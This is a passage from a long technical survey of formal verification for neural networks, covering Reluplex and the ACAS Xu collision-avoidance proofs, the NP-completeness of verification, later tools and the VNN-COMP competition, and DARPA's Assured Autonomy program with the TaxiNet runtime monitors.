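3. Pick a ReLU whose two variables disagree and change one of them to match the other. If this breaks a linear constraint, repair that with simplex.
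4. If the same ReLU keeps needing repair, split the problem in two. The unit is active in one half and inactive in the other. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues split after five repairs.

In the example, the search might start with every variable at 0 and reach y = 1.5 by setting a₁ to 1 and a₂ to 0.5. This violates the first ReLU, because z₁ is still 0. Raising z₁ to 1 means setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0, but this makes z₂ equal to −1, so a₂ should be 0. Correcting a₂ brings y down to 1, below the target. Each repair breaks another constraint, and eventually Reluplex splits on the first unit. If that unit is active, z₁ is at least 0, so z₂ is at most 0, a₂ is 0, and y = z₁ ≤ 1. If it is inactive, a₁ is 0 and y = a₂ ≤ 1. Neither case can reach 1.5, so Reluplex establishes that there is no violation without splitting on the second unit.

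Some searches need no split. If the target were y ≥ 0.5, Reluplex could set a₁ to 0.5, change x₁ so that z₁ is also 0.5, and find that every constraint holds. The input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0 would then be a counterexample to any requirement that y stay below 0.5.

Two further techniques reduce the number of splits. Reluplex narrows the range of each variable as it works, and once the range of some z excludes negative values, it can treat that unit as active for the rest of the branch. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the units determined the state of all the others. When a branch ends in a contradiction, Reluplex also identifies which split caused it. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex can undo the last three at once.

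Katz and colleagues proved that the method is sound and complete. Their program does not fully guarantee these properties because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of steps. The program checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrects it if it is too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

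### The test on aircraft collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu system tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. An early version looked up its advice in a table that took up more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers worried that this was too much for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

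Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The time until the aircraft reach the same altitude and the previous advisory determine which of the 45 networks is used.

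Developers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out faults between the tested points. The networks also suited formal verification better than an image classifier would have. Each input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can write requirements for the networks without defining what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements, some on a single network and others on most or all of them. Four of them show the range of outcomes:

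| Requirement | Result | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in altitude, the advice is never a strong turn | timed out on the one network tested | not reported |
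| If they are far apart in altitude and the last advice was "weak left," the new advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | violated by the one network tested | 11 hours |

The violation in the last row was a real fault, because the network's output differed from that of the table it was supposed to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

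Thirty-five of 36 networks failed another requirement, that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and slow. The researchers later judged the networks' behavior acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn, they may keep advising one even when the intruder is distant. The requirement was wrong, which is an example of the validity problem that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had distinguished from verification.

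The proofs are also narrower than their verbal descriptions suggest. The proof about an approaching intruder covers distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with the two aircraft flying almost directly at each other at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. They would meet in less than a second, so the proof does not cover the earlier moments when a turn would be more useful. None of the ten requirements addresses whether following the advice prevents a collision. Other researchers had analyzed a table-based version of the controller to find situations from which no collision could occur, and Katz and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches.

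General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on these networks. The researchers tested several of them on eight easier problems, each of which had a counterexample, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The widely used solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, solved three in about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split cases.

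Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advice. At one of the five points they tried, it took 6 seconds to prove that changing the inputs by up to 0.01 each would not alter it, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. A larger region contains more combinations of active and inactive units. At another point, Reluplex found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved there were none within 0.025.

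Such proofs cover only the area around individual points. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) tried to choose more useful regions. Their program groups known inputs that lie close together and share a label, then uses Reluplex to check the whole region around each group. It can also prove a weaker requirement, that no input in a region gets one particular wrong label. An engineer might, for instance, tolerate a network that mistakes a green traffic light for yellow but insist that it never mistakes red for green. The researchers tested the program on ACAS Xu and a network that reads handwritten digits. They found regions that were entirely safe, others that were safe only against certain labels, and several adversarial examples.

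### Why no known method is fast on every network

A clever method might avoid most of the combinations, so their number alone does not show that verification is hard. Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints and produces an output that meets others. If a program could always decide this in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, then thousands of other hard problems would have fast solutions too.

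The first part of the proof is that a violation is easy to check by running the proposed input through the network. The second is a translation from 3-SAT, a logic problem already known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r," and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them.

To turn this into a network, write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not r" becomes 1 − r. The clause above then has the value

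1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r))).

If p and q are false and r is true, the clause fails. The inner sum is 0, the ReLU outputs 1, and the clause has the value 0. If p and q are true and r is false, the inner sum is 3, the ReLU gets −2 and outputs 0, and the clause has the value 1. It has the value 1 whenever at least one of its three parts is true, and the ReLU keeps it from going higher. The network adds up the values of all n clauses, so it can output n only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether an output of n is possible could solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. (Inputs to a network can also be fractions, so the full proof uses additional ReLUs to force each one close to 0 or 1.)

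Researchers often went further and said that the worst case must take exponential time. They usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT itself needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which gives an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. The usual argument for an exponential worst case therefore no longer holds, but the NP-completeness result still stands because it depends only on the translation. A polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks would still prove that P equals NP, which remains an open question. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically give a faster verifier, because the proof translates formulas into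 networks, not the reverse.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. ACAS Xu has far too many combinations to check one by one, but Reluplex still proved most of the requirements.

### Other methods from 2016 to 2019

Other researchers reduced the need for splitting by reasoning about approximations. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced each ReLU with three linear inequalities. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output a satisfies

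a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph, these inequalities enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU's bent line. Linear programming can work with all the triangles at once.

The triangles solve the small example without splitting. Both sums lie between −1 and 1, so a₁ ≤ (z₁ + 1)/2 and a₂ ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2. Since z₂ = −z₁, adding these gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. Unlike interval bounds, the triangles preserve the relation between the two units.

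The triangles also allow values that the network can never produce. When x₁ = x₂, both units output 0, but each triangle allows up to 0.5. Ehlers combined the approximation with a search that splits on individual units, which makes the method complete. Before each split, the program checks whether the triangles rule out the current branch. If they do, it records the combination responsible to avoid trying it again. The method also handles units that output the largest of their inputs, which image classifiers often use and Reluplex did not support. Ehlers tested it on collision avoidance and on a network that reads handwritten digits, where some queries ran out of time.

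Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, gives up completeness for speed. It replaces the exact set of values a program can produce with a simpler shape that contains it. Interval bounds are the simplest version. In 2018, Timon Gehr and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, published AI2, which can also use zonotopes, shapes that keep track of how quantities depend on one another. In the example, a zonotope would record that z₂ is −z₁. AI2 carries one of these shapes through the network layer by layer, without searching exhaustively through combinations. If the final shape stays within the allowed outputs, the requirement holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the shape may include outputs the network can't produce. AI2 could handle convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers, that were too large for exact methods at the time.

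*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues at Oxford, uses the fact that digital images are discrete. A color value in a photograph is a whole number from 0 to 255, so only finitely many images lie near a given one. If ten of the values can each rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, there are 3^10, or 59,049, images to check. With a hundred values there are about 5 × 10^47, too many to check one by one. The Oxford method searches sets of changes in one layer and then carries the analysis into deeper layers. If the steps are small enough that no misclassification can lie between two neighboring points, the search is guaranteed to find any that exist.

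Huang and colleagues tested their tool on networks that classify digits, small color photographs, traffic signs and images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 kinds of object. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the method works on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but requires a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues objected that finding no errors is only reliable if the finite set of points checked represents the whole region, whereas Reluplex also covers the points in between.

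In 2019, Katz and colleagues released Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. It supports any piecewise-linear activation function and can split a query into parts and work on them in parallel.

| Method | Sound? | Complete? | Networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer-by-layer search (Huang and colleagues) | yes, for the finite set of changes it searches | only if the steps are small enough | image classifiers, up to VGG16 |
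| Reluplex (Katz and colleagues) | yes, apart from rounding errors | yes, given enough time | ACAS Xu, 300 ReLUs |
| Linear relaxation with splitting (Ehlers) | yes | yes, given enough time | collision avoidance and digit recognition |
| Abstract interpretation (AI2) | yes | no | convolutional image classifiers |
| Marabou | yes, apart from rounding errors | yes, given enough time | ACAS Xu and others of similar size |

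The tasks in these rows are not equally hard, so the first method's result on VGG16 does not show that it is far ahead of the others. Checking a few kinds of change to one photograph is a much smaller problem than checking every speed and angle at which two aircraft might meet.

A network's design also affects how hard it is to verify. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than those with a few wide ones. The ACAS Xu developers had replaced one network with 45 smaller ones because of hardware limits, and this also made the proofs easier. Other researchers trained networks specifically to be easy to certify. Kuper and colleagues thought practical use would require verifying networks with thousands of units or more, and described the state of the art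 as "limited to small systems."

### How large a network can researchers verify now?

The best measure of progress is VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the next competition, to which eleven teams submitted tools. Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. Teams gain 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer.

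The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It uses a graphics processor to calculate linear bounds, which are related to Ehlers's triangles, and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple uses similar bounds but never splits, and it produced only 544 proofs. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months.

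The improvement since 2017 is clearest on ACAS Xu, which is still one of the benchmarks. Three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours to prove the first requirement in the earlier table for each network it could verify, and it timed out on four. PyRAT, the French tool that came third, proved the same requirement for all 45 networks in less than three seconds each. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since PyRAT ran with a graphics processor.

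The winner's results on other benchmarks show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet-16, image classification | 138 million | 18 of 18, all proofs |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200, all proofs |

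VGGNet-16 (also called VGG16) was the largest network in the competition. Its 18 questions cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the entire image. Each question concerns a limited region around one image, so the proofs do not establish that the network classifies images correctly in general.

The vision transformers are roughly 2,000 times smaller, but the winner left more than a third of the questions about them unanswered. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply computed quantities together and use several kinds of curved function, which are harder to bound than ReLUs. The benchmark's designers had already simplified the networks to two or three layers, and the networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The requirement was only that the label stay the same when each color value changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

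Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This result needs caution because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find adversarial examples, so a tool that wrongly claimed a proof would probably not be caught there. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, received 94 such penalties, and even the winner received one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A method can be sound in theory while the program implementing it has bugs. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require each tool to produce a proof when it reports that a requirement holds.

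Frontier language models are far larger than these networks. Their developers mostly keep the sizes secret, but Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 13 million times as many as the competition's largest vision transformer.

The competition includes one benchmark about language, which covers requests for risky medical advice and questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The winner solved all 1,080 verification problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A proof shows that the small network gives the right label to every list whose numbers fall within set ranges. It does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or any rewording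 whose numbers fall outside those ranges.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper from 2026, applies a related method to a complete language model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The method aims to certify that small changes to the numbers representing the model's input do not change the next token, or piece of text, that it predicts. It multiplies its estimate of the possible error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 percent of the samples at one size of change, but tests showed that some certificates were false. With a factor of 2, it certified 40 percent, and the tests found no false certificates. The tests covered 150 combinations of text and size of change for GPT-2, so they support using a factor of 2 but do not prove that it is always large enough.

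## What did DARPA's Assured Autonomy program fund, and what did it deliver?

Assured Autonomy paid companies and universities to develop ways of showing that a vehicle with learned parts is safe. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned to run it from May 2018 to April 2022. The teams released about two dozen tools and tested some of their methods on an aircraft, an off-road vehicle and an underwater vehicle. They proved safety properties of several small systems controlled by neural networks. For an aircraft that steers by camera, they relied mainly on monitors that check the network while it runs.

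### Evidence for a system that keeps changing

Engineers traditionally show that a system is safe by following a strict development process and testing the result. Sandeep Neema, who managed Assured Autonomy at DARPA, said in August 2017 that this practice assumes the system will not learn or change after deployment.

A developer could instead compare a vehicle's accident rate with that of human drivers. In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for prospective applicants, Neema (2017) cited an estimate by the research organization RAND that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. A software update partway through would also weaken the evidence from the earlier miles. Simulation can replace some of the driving, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about rare, severe accidents.

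The program built on the assurance case, a structured argument that links safety claims about a system to the evidence for them. The top claim might be that an aircraft stays on the taxiway. Claims about the brakes and the steering software would support it, and each of those would rest on test results or a proof.

DARPA wanted engineers to keep checking this argument after delivery. The program's web page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines continual assurance as assurance that engineers provide provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate as the system and its environment change. Neema called the provisional part conditional evidence, because it supports a claim only while its assumptions hold. Seshia and colleagues had proposed much the same thing, a car that monitors the assumptions behind its own proof.

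Neema divided the work into four technical areas:

- Design for assurance: tools that prove properties of systems with learned components, or search simulations for failures.
- Assurance monitoring and control: safer learning algorithms, and monitors that enforce safety limits or detect data unlike the training data. (Both problems were also on the list that Amodei and colleagues published in 2016.)
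- Dynamic assurance: assurance cases that a computer can reevaluate during operation.
- Integration and experimentation: vehicles and test problems for the other teams to use.

### From a proof to a monitor to the assurance case

A team led by Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, developed one argument across the first three areas about TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. A neural network uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate the plane's distance from the centerline and the angle of its heading. A handwritten controller then uses those estimates to steer the plane.

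The team did not try to prove the network correct. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) explained that aircraft software must do what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers normally show this by tracing the code to requirements and checking that their tests exercise all of it. Nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements. Tests can also exercise all of a network's code so easily that doing so shows little, as Cofer (2023) pointed out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

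Collins therefore built a system around the network that can slow or stop the plane:

1. At design time, the engineers gave the software components contracts of the form "if the input meets this assumption, the output meets this guarantee," and checked them with a tool called AGREE. A program then generated the contingency manager, the component that can stop the plane, from a formal specification, together with a proof that the generated code is correct.
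2. That proof is only useful if the contingency manager knows where the plane is. During operation, three monitors estimate this without using the network. They use GPS, inertial sensors and conventional image processing. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and the contingency manager orders normal speed, slow or halt, depending on where the plane is and where it would come to rest.
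3. A tool called Resolute puts the proof into the assurance case. It supports the claim that the selector and the contingency manager are correct. Other parts of the argument cover the variety of monitors and the choice of emergency actions.

Another part of the program developed "assurance measures," numerical estimates, updated during operation, of how certain it is that a property holds, such as the accuracy of a network's output. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes these measures and applies them to an aircraft system with a learned image processor. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) develops the approach further for aircraft taxiing.

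To test the monitors, Collins used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning pictures and then used to steer at four in the afternoon. The monitors detected the problem and intervened. Cofer presented individual demonstrations and gave no failure rate.

The argument works even if the network makes many errors, because the plane stops before an error becomes dangerous. But it depends on having a second way to measure the same thing. Cofer asked whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favorable case because GPS can locate a plane without using images. A car that has to recognize pedestrians has no equally simple alternative.

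### The targets, the schedule and the teams

Neema's briefing included a table of goals, which he labeled as illustrative. Applicants had to propose their own metrics, so the figures were DARPA's ambitions rather than contractual commitments.

| Measure | Before the program | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State dimensions | 10 or more, with no learned components | 20 | 40 | 100 |
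| Learned components | none | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Monitoring overhead | no figure | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence | no figure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials, relative to the baseline | 10,000 to 100,000 trials | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

State dimensions are the quantities needed to describe a system at one moment. A car on a straight road has two, position and speed. Monitoring overhead is the extra computing the monitors need, as a share of what the system normally uses. Meeting the last goal would have left only 10 to 100 physical trials.

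Phase 1 was to last 18 months, and the other two phases 15 months each. Neema gave no budget in the briefing. In December 2017 he told the news site C4ISRNET that "providing comprehensive proofs is really hard."

DARPA had expected two test platforms but used three in Phase 1:

| Platform | Evaluated by | Research teams | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small aircraft, on the ground | Boeing | Berkeley, Collins Aerospace, SGT | follow the centerline and avoid obstacles |
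| Polaris MRZR off-road vehicle | US Army | HRL Laboratories | follow a planned path around obstacles |
| Underwater vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt, University of Pennsylvania | inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map |

Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. On another team, the software company Galois and four universities worked on training networks to be provably correct, generating tests and recovering from errors during operation, according to Galois' *Assured Learning*.

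Phase 1 ended roughly on schedule. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), Boeing's aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and went around it, and stopped when something obscured its camera or added noise to the images. HRL Laboratories searched for situations in which its neural networks would be unsafe, confirmed them in simulation, and tested its software on the Army vehicle. On the vehicle, a learned component with some proved properties separated the ground from obstacles in laser measurements. DARPA reported better performance than a baseline system but gave no numbers. Neema said the technologies needed important further work before anyone could deploy them.

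### Proving that a network controls a vehicle safely

The ACAS Xu proofs from 2017 each covered a single decision by the network. In a closed loop, each decision changes the network's next input. If TaxiNet reports that a plane is on the centerline when it is 5 meters to the right and pointing 10 degrees further right, the controller steers straight ahead. At 5 meters per second, the plane drifts 0.87 meters to the right every second. This hardly matters if the error lasts one second, but if it persists, the plane reaches the edge of a 20-meter-wide runway in about six seconds.

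Reachability tools check such systems by following all possible runs at once:

1. Start with the set of all states in which the system might begin.
2. Compute a set that contains every output the network could give in those states.
3. Use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the system could reach by the next decision.
4. Repeat until the end of the period, and check whether any of the sets contains an unsafe state.

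If none of the computed sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for the period analyzed. As with AI2, the sets can be larger than necessary, so an overlap may be a false alarm. In a closed loop, the excess can also grow from step to step, because each calculation starts from the previous result.

*Verisig* (2018) introduced a way to analyze a neural network with existing formal methods programs, which compute reachable sets for physical systems described by differential equations. It converts the network into such a system. The method handles networks whose units apply the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. For a fixed input x, let g(t) = σ(tx). Then g starts at 0.5 when t = 0, changes at the rate x·g·(1 − g), and equals σ(x) when t = 1. Following this equation from t = 0 to t = 1 therefore computes the unit's output. Verisig does this for each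 layer in turn and then continues with the vehicle's equations.

The researchers applied it to a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, whose state had six dimensions. They proved that the drone would stay within 0.32 meters of its planned path, and therefore miss the obstacles, from any starting position in a square 10 centimeters wide. They had to divide the square into 16 parts and prove the result for each, which took about seven and a half hours of computing in total.

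Their other example was a standard exercise for learning programs, in which a weak car has to roll back and forth to get up a hill. The exercise is usually considered solved if a controller's average score over 100 trials is at least 90. Using Verisig, they proved that their controller would score at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.40. They could not prove this for the remaining positions, between −0.60 and −0.59, where they found a start with a score of 88. An average over random trials could easily have hidden this low score.

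### A cruise control that friction made unsafe

Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) presented NNV, a more general tool from Vanderbilt University. NNV can represent a set of states as a "star", which contains the points reached from a center by moving along a combination of directions, with linear limits on how far to go in each. Applying a layer's weights changes the center and the directions but not the limits. If a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, the exact method splits the star in two. A faster method encloses both parts in one larger star.

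The exact method took 23 minutes to determine whether each of the 45 networks met one of the ACAS Xu requirements, compared with almost eight hours for Reluplex and seven minutes for ReluVal, another specialized tool. The faster star method took less than a minute but confirmed only 29 of the 42 networks that meet the requirement. The method using zonotopes, the shapes that AI2 uses, confirmed only two.

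NNV's closed-loop example is adaptive cruise control, in which a neural network with five layers of 20 units controls the car. The car is traveling at about 30 meters per second, 59 to 62 meters behind another car, when the car in front suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap has to stay above 10 meters plus the distance the rear car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, for a total of about 52 meters at the start.

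With a simple linear model of the cars' motion, NNV proved the system safe if the front car was initially traveling at 29 to 30 meters per second. The system was unsafe if the front car was initially traveling at less than 27 meters per second. Tran and colleagues then added a small friction term to the equations and were surprised to find the system unsafe at every speed they tested. They had trained the network on the model without friction, and it performed poorly when friction was added.

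The proof for the linear model was mathematically correct, but it no longer held after a small correction to the physics. To use it as conditional evidence, an engineer would need a monitor to check whether the real car still moves as the model predicts.

### How TaxiNet failed in simulation

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues studied TaxiNet with VerifAI, the Berkeley group's falsification software. Boeing required the plane to always stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. The researchers relaxed this requirement because the plane started up to 8 meters away in many of the tests. Instead, it had to come within 1.5 meters in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

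Boeing gave Berkeley the TaxiNet network without identifying the training images. The researchers tested it in a flight simulator, varying the plane's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement only 55.2 percent of the time.

Plotting the results revealed some of the causes. TaxiNet failed consistently in dim early-morning light. It also veered off the runway near an intersection with another runway, where the painted markings were hard to see. Its failures on clear afternoons were harder to explain, because the pictures were bright. The researchers noticed that the plane's shadow moved into view shortly after noon. When they repeated the tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

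They also repeated failed runs using the plane's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every repeated run met the requirement, so the network had caused all of the failures. In the track tests in Concord, by contrast, most failures came from the car's planning.

The researchers then retrained the network with the same number of pictures, drawn from more varied conditions:

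| Version | Met the relaxed requirement | Left the runway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

The retrained network performed consistently throughout the day but still had trouble at the intersection, so the researchers added more training images from that part of the runway. Even the best version in the table missed the requirement in about one run in six. The tests were deliberately hard, with starting headings up to 30 degrees off, so this failure rate does not apply to ordinary taxiing.

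### A proof for a smaller taxiing network

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) addresses whether anyone could prove that a system using TaxiNet, a network of 24 layers, stays on the runway. It looks for assumptions about the network's outputs that would make the rest of the system safe, and does not analyze the layers directly.

A much smaller network for the same task did allow a direct proof. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) reduces each picture to 8 by 16 gray pixels and uses a network with 32 ReLUs, partly so that a verifier could handle it. But verification also requires defining which pictures the camera might take, and it is as hard to define a runway in pixels as it is to define a pedestrian.

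In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a second network, a generator, to produce a realistic picture for any position and heading. (Sydney Katz of Stanford is not the Guy Katz who developed Reluplex, and NASA funded this work, not DARPA.) The generator has two further inputs for other variations, such as whether a dash of the centerline is in view. Connecting it to the steering network gives a combined network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

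The controller computes the steering angle as φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the estimated distance from the centerline in meters and θ is the estimated heading error in degrees. The researchers divided all combinations of position and heading into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could cause, and the researchers used these angles to compute every cell the plane could enter next. They marked all cells beyond the runway's edge as failures, then repeatedly marked every cell from which the plane might reach a marked cell. A plane that starts in one of the remaining unmarked cells can never leave the runway.

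These included every starting position on the runway, as long as the heading was reasonably straight. A plane that started within 10 meters of the centerline and 10 degrees of the right heading would reach a small region near the center within 16 seconds and stay there.

This is a closed-loop proof for a system that steers by camera, but it covers only pictures the generator can produce. The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 pictures from a 200-meter stretch of runway. They left for later work other weather and times of day, the conditions in which Fremont and colleagues had found most of TaxiNet's failures. They also excluded extreme values of the two extra inputs because the generator often produced flawed pictures at those values.

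*SAVER* (2024) tested the same taxiing problem with random noise in every pixel. The plane started 5 meters from the centerline with a heading error of 10 degrees. It was required to have at least a 90 percent chance of being within 1 meter of the centerline after 100 meters, or 20 seconds, and it did not meet that requirement. This result is compatible with the proof, which did not cover noisy pictures.

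### The Vanderbilt toolchain and the underwater vehicle

Vanderbilt University's main contribution was a set of connected tools for engineers who build vehicles with learned components. Vanderbilt's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes how the tools support modeling a vehicle, collecting data, training and verifying networks, and building the assurance case. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) explains that an engineer can link a claim in the assurance case directly to a test result or a proof.

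The toolchain's assurance monitors check whether an input resembles the training data. They use conformal prediction, which scores how unusual each input is and compares that score with the scores of known examples. If a new sonar image were more unusual than 995 of 1,000 known images, the monitor would warn that the network's answer may be unreliable, because only about one in 200 ordinary images would score that high. This check doesn't require the correct answer.

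In the Phase 1 test, Northrop Grumman's underwater vehicle inspected a structure on the seafloor with only basic instructions about its mission. DARPA reported that the vehicle used much less time and energy than before and did in one mission what would normally take several. These are performance improvements, and DARPA gave no comparable measurement of safety.

The group also prepared an assurance case for the BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle that follows pipelines while avoiding rocks and plants. The group identified hazards and argued that engineers had reduced each risk as far as reasonably practicable. It used ReSonAte, one of the program's tools, to estimate how the risk changes during a mission. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) later used this case as an example to test whether language models can write assurance cases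 from templates.

### How the results compare with the targets

Only the first target allows a rough comparison. The quadrotor and the cruise control each had six state dimensions and one network, and the taxiing proof had two dimensions, all well short of the 20 dimensions suggested for Phase 1. The taxiing method would also be hard to extend, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 128 divisions per dimension, six dimensions would require about 4 trillion cells. NNV and Verisig avoid this by following a few large sets, but they must keep those sets from growing too large.

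DARPA's report on Phase 1 gives no figures for the other targets, which were monitoring overhead, conditional evidence and physical trials saved. The 4,000 simulated runs of TaxiNet helped find faults, but they do not show how many real trials Boeing could have skipped.

Vanderbilt's own goal was to verify networks as large as the image classifier VGG-16 in less than an hour. Tran and colleagues reported in 2020 that NNV could analyze how VGG-16 responds to altered images, but they did not say how long the analysis took.

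The program's clearest result is its tools. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal offers NNV, VerifAI, Scenic, Marabou, and a prover that handles physical systems and generates run-time monitors. Formal verification tools are the portal's largest group apart from a mixed "other" category, and only one entry is specifically for managing assurance cases. A late DARPA briefing, *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, also lists a competition for neural network verifiers as one of the program's achievements.

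### Use in certification and defense

Collins then worked on a harder problem, avoiding other aircraft in flight. In the demonstration Cofer described in 2023, a neural network and a conventional backup program each proposed a route. The run-time system predicted where each route would lead and chose between them. The tests included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network.

The team also used Marabou to examine a Boeing collision avoidance network. As the engineers expected, the network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away. But the team also found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Certification rules are meant to exclude this kind of unintended behavior.

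Aviation regulators had begun to take up verification by then. In April 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) completed a joint project on formal methods for learned components, which they tested on a network that estimates how much longer a piece of equipment will last. Collins wanted regulators to accept formal proofs as one way to meet certification objectives. An industry committee was also drafting a standard, AS6983, that would require developers to show how a network handles new inputs, small disturbances and conditions near the limits of its intended use.

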